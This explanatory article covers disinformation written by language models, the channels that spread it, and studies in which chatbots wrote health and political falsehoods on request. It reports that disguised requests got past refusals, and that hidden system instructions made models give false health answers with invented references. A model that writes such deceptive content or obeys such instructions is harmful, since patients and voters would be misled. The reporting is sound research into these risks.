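# Tailored political and health disinformation written by language models, and the channels that decide how far it spreads

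## What tailored disinformation is and what carries it to an audience

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Tailored disinformation is worded for a particular audience, such as young parents, retired voters or people with a chronic illness. Propagandists produced it long before computers could write, but each extra version took time to write, and a version for readers abroad needed a writer who knew their language and habits. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removed most of that work. A model can write a message in seconds and rewrite it for another age group, country or political camp. It is much less clear that models have made it easier to get anyone to read the result.

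Misinformation is the broader term and covers false content regardless of intent. Someone who forwards a fake cure in good faith spreads misinformation but not disinformation. Usage varies, so counts from different studies do not always cover the same things. For example, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods whose makers and sharers do not know they are false.

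Tailoring means rewording the same false claim to suit different audiences. Suppose someone wants a town to believe, falsely, that a new treatment process has made its tap water unsafe. A version for parents of small children might focus on baby formula and school drinking fountains, while a version for retired residents might focus on heart medication and the cost of bottled water on a fixed income.

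Microtargeting means using data about people to choose who receives a message, for instance by paying a platform to show an advertisement only to accounts it classes as parents in that town. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) also describes it as a form of content delivery. It is separate from tailoring, though people often confuse the two. An operator can send one generic message to a narrow group, or post a carefully tailored one where anyone might see it. Tailoring is largely wasted if the message doesn't reach the people it was written for, since the baby-formula version would do little to persuade a 70-year-old.

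A delivery channel is whatever puts content before people, such as social media accounts, advertisements, news outlets, search results or chatbots. Channels differ in who controls what gets through. João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos compares several of them in a chapter of the guide for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). On Facebook or TikTok, a ranking algorithm determines how prominently a post appears in other people's feeds, though on some platforms advertisers can pay to bypass the ranking. WhatsApp has no such ranking, and a message travels only as far as people forward it. If every member of a full group of 256, the limit at the time, forwarded a message to another full group, about 65,500 people would have it after one round and 16.7 million after two. This is unrealistic because it assumes that everyone forwards the message and that no two groups overlap, but it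 shows why a channel without advertising or ranking can still carry a rumor across a country.

### From writing to action

The water message has to go through several steps before anyone acts on it, and the operator can fail at each. Someone has to write the text, then publish it through an account, website or advertising account that the platform has not shut down. The post then has to appear on people's screens (exposure), and those people have to read it instead of scrolling past (attention). Some readers come to believe the claim, or at least to doubt the water company. A few of them act by buying bottled water, complaining to the council, voting differently, or passing the post on. Passing it on may help the operator most, because it returns the message to the exposure step with a new audience and a sender they know.

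Researchers divide the chain differently. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) say a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing the text, and an audience whose beliefs the text affects. They wanted to find where a developer, a platform or a government could intervene. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) uses five stages adapted from cybersecurity, from profiling the targets to evading attribution, and grades the evidence on each. It grades the evidence as strong for content creation and for effects on readers' thinking, but the evidence on delivery is only indirect. This is a problem because much of the disagreement about AI and disinformation is about delivery.

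Language models save money mostly in the early stages of a campaign. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) reports that they make it cheaper to produce plausible content, adapt it to audiences, translate it, simulate personas, test different framings, and flood a topic with material. Goldstein and colleagues point to a later saving. Investigators have often uncovered campaigns because the accounts kept pasting the same sentences, but a model can word every post differently, so the accounts may survive longer. This helps with publication, but it does not pay for advertising, supply real followers, or give people more time to read.

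### Reach times effect

A simple relation ties the steps together:

*people moved = people reached × effect per person reached*

"Reached" counts the people on whose screens the content appears. "Effect per person reached" is the share of them whose beliefs or behavior change as a result, so it depends on both attention and persuasion. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that influence can be measured only as a change in behavior from what would probably have happened anyway. If a resident who already distrusted the water company clicks "like" on a post, that counts as engagement, but the post has not influenced that person.

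In a hypothetical example, the water post appears in 10,000 people's feeds, one person in five reads it, and one reader in fifty comes to believe it. That makes 2,000 readers and 40 new believers, who are 0.4 percent of the people reached. If a language model tailors the text so well that it persuades twice as many readers, the operator gains 80 believers. If a celebrity instead shares the original text with a million people, the operator gains 4,000 at the same rates. Better wording alone could not produce 4,000 believers in the original audience, because only 2,000 people read the post.

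The total effect of disinformation is the size of its audience multiplied by its average effect per person, so doubling either one doubles the total. Audience size can vary much more, from a few dozen people to tens of millions, while the effect per person cannot exceed 100 percent and in politics is usually tiny. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections at zero. They also cite a trial in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact.

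But the terms are not independent. Most of the celebrity's million followers probably live elsewhere and drink different water, so the effect on them is nil. A large audience also doesn't guarantee consequences. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed 112 false items that the British charity Full Fact had checked. AI involvement was suspected in all of them, and the fact-checkers established it beyond doubt in 33. People saw the items tens of millions of times in total. The researchers judged that 66 of the 112 had little or no potential for specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. These are expert assessments, not measured effects, but they are a reason not to treat view counts as a measure of harm.

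Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply the same relation to real prices and audience sizes. They studied ordinary political persuasion, not disinformation. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, a conversation with a chatbot shifted opinions about as much as a campaign video did. In the immigration experiment, both raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, an effect that fell to about 5 points five weeks later.

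The team then estimated how many votes each method would win outside a survey. A month of unskippable YouTube ads could reach an estimated 42 million people. Because viewers at home pay less attention than survey participants, the team cut the ad's lasting effect to a hundredth, or 0.05 percentage points, which gives 21,000 votes. The team left the chatbot's effect at 5 percentage points. But people have to agree to talk to a chatbot, and the survey platform Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, which gives 5,500 votes. On these assumptions, the ads would win almost four times as many votes as the chatbot, even though their effect per person is a hundred times smaller.

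Those vote totals are estimates, and the assumptions behind them favor the chatbot. The cut to a hundredth was the lowest guess among 12 experts. Their median guess was 14 percent, which in the same calculation gives the ads about 294,000 votes. However, on the team's assumptions the chatbot cost less per vote, at $48 to $74 against $100 for the ads. The team also recruited outside Prolific, using ads on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a chat. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the ad had a real exchange with the chatbot, but the same rate across half of American adults would yield 57,000 votes. Recruitment therefore limited the chatbot, and Chen and colleagues expected that limit to ease as more people use chatbots anyway.

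### The argument that distribution is the bottleneck

If the effect of disinformation depends mostly on its reach, and language models mainly make writing cheaper, then models should change much less than their fluency suggests. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued this in 2023 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, and later checked it against 78 election deepfakes. They grant that AI makes false text and images much cheaper to produce, and that it may help operators sound more familiar with a foreign culture. But getting a falsehood into people's feeds still costs far more than making it, and in their view generative AI doesn't lower that cost. In a summary post, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they call the technology a cost reduction for bad actors, not a new capability.

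Their example is a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market in 2023. An AI tool made the image, and did it poorly enough that the bars of a fence blurred together. An edited photograph or an old picture of a bombing would have worked too. But the hoaxer did need the blue check mark that Twitter was selling by then, which made the account look like a news organization, and the several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that shared the image.

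Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, reach a similar conclusion by taking three common fears in turn.

On quantity, they argue that demand, not supply, limits how much false content people consume. The internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads. The average user sees very little, and most of the consumption comes from a small, very active minority who seek it out, often strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions. More supply would matter only if those people could not already find what they want.

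They note that forgers could always have made their work look more professional but often did not bother. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would never see the more polished forgeries. Reliable publishers can also use the same tools. Because reliable content is so much more common, they calculate that AI would have to add 20 to 100 times as much appeal to misinformation as to reliable news before misinformation gained more overall.

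On personalization, they distinguish the message from the systems that deliver it, which AI-written text does not improve. They add that microtargeted political messages have shown small effects at best, and that models had no direct information about the individuals they would be writing for. That last point is now dated. By 2025, Simon and Altay noted that ChatGPT and Gemini could remember users' preferences, and that models can guess a person's location or occupation from what that person writes, but they still doubted that political operators would obtain such data.

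The argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that false content is already so cheap and plentiful that there is no unmet demand for more. The second is that attention is scarce and goes mostly to sources people already follow. The third is that better or more personal wording adds little to the content's effect on each person. The fourth is that language models do not much change the cost of reaching people.

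The claim about plentiful supply looks solid for large, rich democracies, where Simon, Altay and Mercier say most of their evidence comes from. It is weaker for small languages with few news outlets and in data voids, which are topics with so little reliable information that a false claim dominates what search engines and chatbots find. A new disease or a little-known candidate can create a data void. Simon and Altay restated the case after the 2024 elections and called being seen "the main bottleneck". They concede that AI content could have a stronger impact in data voids, but they see no reason why it should outperform other falsehoods.

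Most critics dispute the claim about the cost of reaching people. In *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), Schneier agreed that "the hard part is distribution", since a propagandist needs fake accounts to post from and others to boost the posts. Meta had just removed 7,704 Facebook accounts belonging to a single Chinese campaign. He expected AI to help with distribution too. A model could run an account that chats about an invented everyday life, joins groups, and only occasionally says something political. One such account has negligible influence, but thousands might have a noticeable effect. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to coordinated AI agents that would pick communities and test messages with little human help. However, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes fully autonomous networks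 of this kind as not yet proven to be in wide use.

In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed organization that ran fake accounts by hand, posted heavily on Twitter about American politics. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as a sign that people overrate such campaigns, while Schroeder and colleagues cite it as an example of the limits of human labor, which AI could lift. They disagree about why the operation had no detectable effect. AI would help if the agency lacked the staff to run more accounts and try more messages, but if its posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, more posts of the same kind would reach the same people.

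Cheap writing might also increase reach indirectly, by letting an operator make more attempts. Suppose one post in 10,000 catches on (another invented figure). An operator who can afford only a hundred posts will probably never have one catch on, but a million posts would produce about a hundred successes, provided platforms do not get better at filtering as the volume grows.

A chatbot is also a delivery channel, because its answers reach users without fake accounts or advertisements. Simon and Altay thought AI companies were unlikely to open this channel to political actors, but outsiders may not need the companies' permission. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit, apparently so that programs collecting text for language models will pick them up.

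### The Breakout Scale

Testing any of this against real cases requires a way to compare how far they spread. Many of the cases are influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. The usual measure is the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* and explained further in a chapter of the guide by Jackson and colleagues. It is based on how many communities the content has reached and how many platforms it is on, both of which an investigator can determine early from public evidence. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or a local paper. "Platform" includes newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities' statements as well as social media.

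| Category | What puts an operation there | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Automated Twitter accounts that repost one another and that nobody else reposts |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
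| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked it up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or leading politician amplifies it | The British opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked, shortly before a general election |
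| Six | It causes a real-world effect or a policy response, or credibly threatens to | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the operation Indian Chronicles |

The water rumor would start in Category One if it appeared in only one residents' group, and would move to Category Four once a regional newspaper repeated it. Uncritical coverage is enough, even without an endorsement, because it carries the rumor to people who never use social media. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because a politician's remark prompts coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star reaches people who do not follow the news.

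Under the 2020 definition of Category Six, any call for violence qualified. The 2022 chapter requires a credible risk of violence, with evidence of both intent and ability, so a vague threat no longer counts.

A long operation can move up and down the scale. One Spamouflage video from November 2020 was posted on YouTube, a Facebook page with no followers, and a cluster of Twitter accounts, and it stayed in Category Two. The Venezuelan foreign minister reposted another to 1.7 million followers, which made it a Category Five moment. Nimmo therefore rates individual moments, and describes Spamouflage as consistently in Category Two with occasional jumps to Five.

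The Breakout Scale counts the communities where posts appear, rather than the people who see them. A partisan Facebook page with many thousands of followers stays in Category One as long as nobody outside its own camp shares its posts, while an operation that scatters posts over dozens of empty forums is in Category Two. Of the six frameworks compared in EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025), the Breakout Scale is the only one that counts communities, and the only one that uses neither views nor shares and reactions.

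Nimmo's scale also doesn't measure persuasion. EU DisinfoLab distinguishes potential impact, which analysts infer from traces such as spread and engagement, from effective impact, meaning changed attitudes or offline actions, which usually takes research on human subjects to establish. Nimmo claims only that his scale measures potential impact. He reasons that an operation fails if nobody sees it, but that being seen doesn't guarantee success. In the relation above, Categories One to Five roughly indicate reach but not the effect per person. Tailoring is meant to raise the effect per person, so a perfectly tailored post and a clumsy one get the same rating if they spread equally far.

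Some operations do not seek a wide audience. A fake neighbor who spends a year winning over thirty members of one residents' group would stay in Category One. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a firm selling influence to clients had used its model Claude to run fake personas. Anthropic also called for new ways to assess operations that build relationships and settle into communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* responds with a framework that also covers private exchanges between a person and an AI system, and false information already inside a model.

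## Health disinformation: blog posts for chosen groups and chatbots that give false answers

Since 2023, Ashley Hopkins of Flinders University in Adelaide and colleagues have been testing whether language models will write health disinformation on request. The tests cover only the writing of disinformation, not its spread. Because the team has repeated them across products and years, they show how unevenly developers have dealt with the problem.

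In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for AI Vigilance*, Menz, Modi and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model for blog posts with false claims about vaccines and vaping, for example that vaccines cause autism or that vaping protects the heart. According to Cosmos' *AI can churn out 17,000 words of disinformation per hour*, two researchers with no special skills did the work and hoped for 50 posts. After 65 minutes they had 102 posts totaling more than 17,000 words, which is on average one post of about 170 words every 38 seconds.

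The posts addressed young adults, young parents, older people, pregnant people and people with chronic illnesses, among others. They had catchy titles, testimonials from invented patients and clinicians, and scientific-looking references. Other AI tools added 20 realistic images in under two minutes, and the team made deepfake videos that blamed vaccines for autism and sudden infant death.

The posts came from OpenAI's Playground, a web page where developers try out models. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat did not help produce posts in large numbers. So even in 2023, whether a model would write this disinformation depended on the product.

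The experiment showed that one model would quickly write posts addressed to the groups it was given. Three years later that speed is unremarkable, and it was never the hard part of a campaign. The experiment did not test whether young parents would find the version written for them more convincing than a generic one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, also distinguishes generating content from studying its effect on readers.

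### The same requests to several chatbots, 2023 to 2025

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) compared five chatbot services more systematically in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*. In September 2023 they asked each one for 40 blog posts, half claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer and half claiming that an "alkaline" diet cures cancer. They described the target audiences briefly, as young adults, parents, older people, or people recently diagnosed with cancer.

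Three services complied almost every time. ChatGPT, with GPT-4, wrote all 40 posts in 38 minutes. Bard wrote 37 in 23 minutes, and Meta's Llama 2 wrote 36 in 51 minutes. One sunscreen post for older readers quoted an invented 65-year-old grandmother who blamed her melanoma on years of sun protection. The tailoring in that post was little more than quoting someone of the reader's own age. An alkaline-diet post described a woman who stopped chemotherapy, changed what she ate and recovered, which is a very dangerous story to tell cancer patients.

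Only two of the 113 posts were identical, so such a campaign would be harder to detect by looking for repeated sentences, although several posts shared passages or titles. ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of its 40 posts that the content was fictional or that readers should check with a doctor. Bard did so in 3 of its 37 posts.

Microsoft's Copilot (the renamed Bing Chat) and Anthropic's Claude 2 refused all 40 requests. They also refused 80 more in which the researchers disguised what they were asking for. Copilot ran on the same GPT-4 as ChatGPT, so Microsoft had probably added its own safeguard on top of the model. Claude 2 refused on two different websites, which suggests its safeguard was in the model itself.

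When the team tested the chatbots again 12 weeks later, Copilot wrote the cancer posts even when the request was undisguised. Microsoft had removed or broken its safeguard in the meantime, and outsiders could not tell which. ChatGPT had become stricter and now complied only with disguised requests. Refusals also varied by topic. Bard, by then running on Google's Gemini Pro, still wrote the cancer posts but refused to claim that vaccines cause autism or that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, perhaps because Google had prepared for the most notorious falsehoods but not for those about sunscreen.

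Menz and colleagues reported their findings to the developers. The companies behind the three services that had complied in September did not acknowledge the report, even after a reminder. Anthropic acknowledged it, as did Poe, the website through which the team had used Claude.

Much the same team repeated the test in late November 2025. For *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent each of six services 30 direct and 60 disguised requests on six false claims, including the two about cancer. The table below shows the number of pieces of disinformation produced, and its December 2023 column covers only the cancer claims.

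| Service | Direct requests, September 2023 (of 40) | Direct requests, December 2023 | Direct requests, November 2025 (of 30) | Disguised requests, November 2025 (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | Refused | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 40 | Refused | 0 | 0 |
| Google Bard, later Gemini | 37 | Complied | 0 | 58 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 | Complied | 14 | 46 |
| Meta's Llama models | 36 | Complied | 14 | 52 |
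| xAI's Grok | Not tested | Not tested | 19 | 35 |

Gemini refused every direct request but fulfilled nearly every disguised one. Modi and colleagues interpret this as a safeguard that responds more to the phrasing of a request than to its substance. Gemini would have scored as well as Claude on a test that used only direct requests.

The columns are not strictly comparable. The 2025 test covered more topics and did not count texts as disinformation if they carried a clear disclaimer that the content was inaccurate, while the 2023 test counted ChatGPT's posts despite their disclaimers. The stricter rule might have excluded some of those 40 posts, so ChatGPT's improvement could be somewhat smaller than it looks. It is probably still real, because the team describes the 2025 results as consistent refusals. All the requests were in English, and the models are now a year old.

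Operators can also use models outside these services. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, produced nearly all the medical disinformation that researchers asked for. GPT-4o, used through Copilot, produced it in 35 of 50 cases. Both DeepSeek models are open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the company can't monitor or switch off. The refusals by Claude and ChatGPT make those two products harder to misuse, but they do little to limit the total supply of false health posts, because a person who wants them needs only one model that will write them.

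### Chatbots set up to answer falsely

Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, tested disinformation from a chatbot that gives false answers to whatever health question a person asks. Unlike the writer of a blog post, someone who spreads disinformation this way doesn't have to guess what people worry about.

Companies that build a chatbot on someone else's model usually connect to it through an application programming interface (API), which lets them attach instructions that apply to every conversation and that users never see. A bank might use these instructions to limit its chatbot to questions about accounts. The researchers used them to tell models to answer health questions incorrectly, in a formal scientific tone. They also told the models to invent references and attribute them to real medical journals, as Cyprus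 Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) reported.

The researchers set up five models this way and asked each model ten questions, twice. The questions listed in The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* include whether vaccines are safe, how HIV spreads, whether depression is a real medical condition, and whether garlic works better than antibiotics.

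| Model | False answers (of 20) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2-90B Vision | 20 |
| xAI's Grok Beta | 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 |

Together, the chatbots gave 88 false answers out of 100. They claimed, for example, that HIV spreads through the air and that 5G phone networks cause infertility. No version of Claude wrote disinformation in the consumer tests in the previous table, yet one gave false answers 40 percent of the time when the instructions came through the developer interface. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, a good result in a consumer app doesn't show how a model will behave once another company has configured it.

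Hopkins stressed to Reuters, Cyprus Mail's source, that these results do not reflect the models' normal behavior. Ordinary chatbots also make many mistakes. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots in which two experts rated 49.6 percent of the answers as problematic. The auditors chose questions likely to draw out errors, which may have inflated that figure, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. These errors are misinformation, since no operator wants the user to get a wrong answer.

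A chatbot that an operator has set up to give false answers can tailor them without an audience profile, because users reveal details about themselves as they talk to it. For example, a woman might ask whether the whooping cough vaccine is safe in the fifth month of pregnancy and mention that her sister's baby had a fever after a shot. The chatbot can use both details in its answer, whereas a blog post for "pregnant people" would have to address the average worry of a large group. If she replies that her midwife recommended the vaccine, the chatbot can talk about midwives in its next answer.

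The chatbot's operator doesn't need to buy data about the user or even know that she exists, because she types in information about herself. This weakens the objection from Simon, Altay and Mercier that models lack information about individual readers. She also asks when she is deciding something, while a post in a feed arrives whether or not she is thinking about the subject.

That argument is based on how chatbots work, and the experiment didn't test it. The ten questions were generic, and the researchers scored whether the answers were false. They didn't measure whether such a conversation would persuade anyone, or do so better than a false blog post.

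A disinformation chatbot also needs users. Modi and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly one adult in six reported using AI chatbots for health information, but those people mostly use well-known products that no outside operator has configured, so an operator would have to draw them to a website instead. The University of South Australia (2025), where Modi works, described the five test chatbots as designed to be embedded in web pages. This kind of disinformation therefore needs less tailoring and microtargeting, but reaching people with it is as hard as with any other new website.

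OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customized versions of ChatGPT, may be an easier way to make or find disinformation chatbots. The team built a prototype there. They also found three public chatbots that gave false answers to 97 percent of the questions, according to RT Magazine's *AI chatbot safeguards fail to stop health disinformation*. Modi said in the University of South Australia's announcement that the misuse "is already happening". The three chatbots are evidence that such tools were publicly available, but not that many people used them.

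### Invented doctors in circulation

Outside the experiments, most of the recent health falsehoods that fact-checkers have found are videos in which an AI-generated doctor recommends a remedy. In one on Instagram, a "doctor" named Huang says that coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice can dissolve kidney stones in three days. The video had more than 49 million views when the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es wrote about it. Its *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) followed 25 such accounts with 397 million views in total, about an eighth of them from this video.

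Maldita.es (2026) also found more than a thousand YouTube channels run by fake doctors, in over thirty languages, with a combined total of almost 1.84 billion views. On Facebook, its report *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 accounts that publish supposed health advice in English or Spanish and have a combined 81.5 million followers. Some pose as grandparents or healers. All 29 Spanish-language accounts with a doctor as their avatar published misinformation about illnesses, and 41 percent of them published misinformation about cancer.

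Many of these videos are for older people. Kim (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health videos on YouTube?"), reports that the Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public agency, examined the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos on "elderly health" from April 2026. AI had a part in 42 of them, and 24 of those featured a fake doctor or other fake expert. Only six of the 100 featured a real expert.

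Sumter, in *This is Medical Advice*, reviewed 101 videos by an AI-generated "Dr. Claire" and sorted their 2,276 claims into 456 distinct ones. In the most popular video, with 1.1 million views, "Dr. Claire" tells seniors that high blood pressure is good for them. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) describes videos aimed at women going through menopause. A TikTok account had altered footage of David Taylor-Robinson, a real professor of children's health, so that he appeared to recommend a supplement for hot flushes and ask husbands to pass the video on.

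It is often unclear whether a language model wrote the scripts. Investigators can usually detect a synthetic face or voice, and in one Facebook video they found the hidden watermark that Google's tools leave, but text carries fewer traces. One clue is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, since language models tend to invent these. McGill University reported such references on a YouTube channel called Senior Secrets, which had more than 17 million views, and found dozens of similar channels.

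Intent is hard to establish too. The people behind "Dr. Claire" may believe the videos' claims about blood pressure, or may never have considered whether they are true. The invented medical credentials are deceptive either way, and by that standard the videos count as disinformation.

Most of this disinformation is made for money. On Instagram, 64 percent of the accounts that Maldita.es followed were selling products, mainly food supplements. Maldita.es' *100% of cancer will disappear in 24 hours* (2026), a study of "doctors" promising cancer cures on YouTube, found that YouTube had shared advertising revenue with 45 percent of the accounts. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* describes 18 TikTok accounts, several of which were not obviously selling anything but had enough followers to qualify for the platform's payments to creators. Large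 accounts can also be sold to buyers who could use them for scams or an influence operation.

These operators have partly solved the problem of reach through the platforms' ranking algorithms. The cancer-cure channels had 145,000 subscribers, but 20 of their videos had 1.7 million views. On Instagram, several accounts had more than 200 times as many views as followers. Maldita.es concludes that most of these viewers must have come from the platforms' recommendations. The accounts also offer rewards for comments, because algorithms tend to show a video to more people when it gets more engagement. The algorithms presumably do the microtargeting too, by showing videos about aging to people who already watch them.

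For the same reason, follower counts are a poor guide to how many people see a particular claim. One of Maldita.es's examples of cancer falsehoods, a video about four fruits that supposedly starve cancer cells, had been viewed a little over 19,000 times, a small number compared with the 81.5 million followers on Facebook.

### From views to harm

Good measurements of reach are scarce. Nearly all the figures above come from public view counters, which may count the same person twice or include people who swipe away after a few seconds, and which don't show viewers' ages or countries. Investigators also find accounts by searching for fake doctors, which turns up the successful ones. This method can show that some of these videos are very popular, but not what share of people's health information comes from them.

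Samples of the most-viewed videos come closer to answering that. The Korean sample is small, but its result is clear. Hallam, a British marketing agency, analyzed a larger sample of 1,198 TikTok health videos. According to The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, 40 percent of the most-viewed ones contained AI-generated content, and the top AI-generated videos averaged 2.5 million views each. TikTok rejected the findings as the work of an agency "with commercial interests". Hallam also counted all AI-generated content, which is not always false.

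TikTok told Science Feedback that it removes more than 98 percent of harmful misinformation before anyone reports it. That is a percentage of the content it removed, so it doesn't show how much misinformation its moderators missed.

TikTok found no violation when Taylor-Robinson's university reported the video. After he and his children complained, the company limited the video's visibility but left it up. It banned the account only after Full Fact got in touch. Google was more thorough in South Korea after a member of parliament raised the issue. Kim reports that it reviewed 51 channels, closed ten of them and deleted 31 videos.

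By the time of the ban, the Taylor-Robinson video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes and 459 comments. Some commenters clearly thought they were watching the real professor, and one was tempted by the supplement but found it expensive. Full Fact asked the company whose products the video promoted whether such links had led to any sales, but it did not answer. So even in this well-documented case, nobody outside the company knows how many viewers bought the products.

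Beyond that, the evidence that people believe this disinformation is anecdotal. A friend's wife nearly fell for the fake Taylor-Robinson until her daughter stepped in. Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* describes a person whose relative preferred the advice of a synthetic "Dr. Valentine" on hydrogen peroxide because the relative believed Valentine was a doctor. These stories are good evidence that some people are taken in, but they don't show how common it is.

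There is even less evidence of harm to health. NHS England's national medical director, Frankie Swords, told the press that many clinicians are seeing more patients who are "worried and confused due to false advice". Her statement covers only worry and confusion, and it doesn't separate AI-generated advice from other false advice. Menz and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States would not have happened if people had followed public health recommendations. That figure shows how much harm can follow when people reject medical advice, but it doesn't measure deaths caused by disinformation, whether written by people or by language models.

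The lack of measured harm is weak evidence that no harm occurred. The video that praises high blood pressure has 1.1 million views. If each view was a different person, and one in 10,000 stopped taking their tablets because of it, 110 people would be at higher risk of a stroke. They would not show up in national statistics, and their doctors would probably never hear about the video.

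## Political disinformation: false stories rewritten for 150 audience profiles

In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in four languages to see whether naming an audience changes how often they refuse. The health experiments did not test this, and they described readers only loosely, as "parents" or "older people". The researchers took 324 false stories from fact-checkers' collections and asked each model for news articles based on them, first with no audience specified and then for 150 audience profiles.

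Each profile combined one of six countries, one of five generations and one of five political positions, from far left to far right. For example, a model might have to write for a far-right millennial in Brazil or a centrist baby boomer in Britain. Models wrote in English for the United States and Britain, Portuguese for Brazil, Hindi for India, and Russian for both Russia and Ukraine. The youngest generation covered children up to the age of 12, so 30 of the 150 profiles describe readers few political campaigns would target. Besides political stories, the collections included celebrity gossip and false claims about COVID-19.

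The team generated three articles per request, for a total of almost 1.6 million texts. The 194,400 tailored articles from OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $527 at a bulk discount, or about a quarter of a cent each. One model was asked to write for a right-wing American baby boomer about people dying after COVID-19 vaccination, and it invented a 67-year-old retired Marine from Texas as one of the dead.

### How the team measured refusals and tailoring

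Human annotators labeled a sample of 424 of the 1.6 million texts, and language models labeled the rest. The annotators sorted the texts into four groups: refusals, articles with a warning, articles without one, and unusable texts that broke off or switched language. They mostly agreed. Google's Gemma 2, which labeled the usable texts in the full set, scored 0.85 against the human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemma 2 was also one of the eight models tested, which is not ideal because it labeled its own articles too.

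Tailoring was much harder to judge. The annotators first used three levels (low, moderate and high) but disagreed so often about the upper two that the team merged them. Even then, two fluent Hindi speakers agreed only 54 percent of the time on whether a text suited the intended generation, which is no better than chance. The model that labeled tailoring in the full set, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, scored 0.68. The tailoring scores below are therefore rough compared with the refusal figures, which are fairly reliable.

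### Refusals with and without an audience

In the table, "complied" means a model wrote a usable article with no refusal and no warning. The table leaves out unusable texts, which makes Vicuna look better than it should, because 30 percent of its tailored texts were unusable. The tailoring score is the share of the three traits (country, generation and politics) that the articles reflected.

| Model | Complied, no audience given (%) | Complied, audience profile given (%) | Tailoring score (%) |
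|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok-2 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 41.0 |
| Mistral NeMo | 87.6 | 96.0 | 57.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 60.6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 83.9 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 76.1 | 74.7 | 43.7 |
| Google's Gemma 2 | 53.5 | 63.6 | 44.9 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4 | 53.3 | 71.8 |

Overall, the models complied with 78.2 percent of requests without an audience profile and 82.2 percent of requests with one. Only Llama 3 complied less often when given a profile. The difference hardly matters to an operator, who would get about 82 articles from a hundred requests instead of 78.

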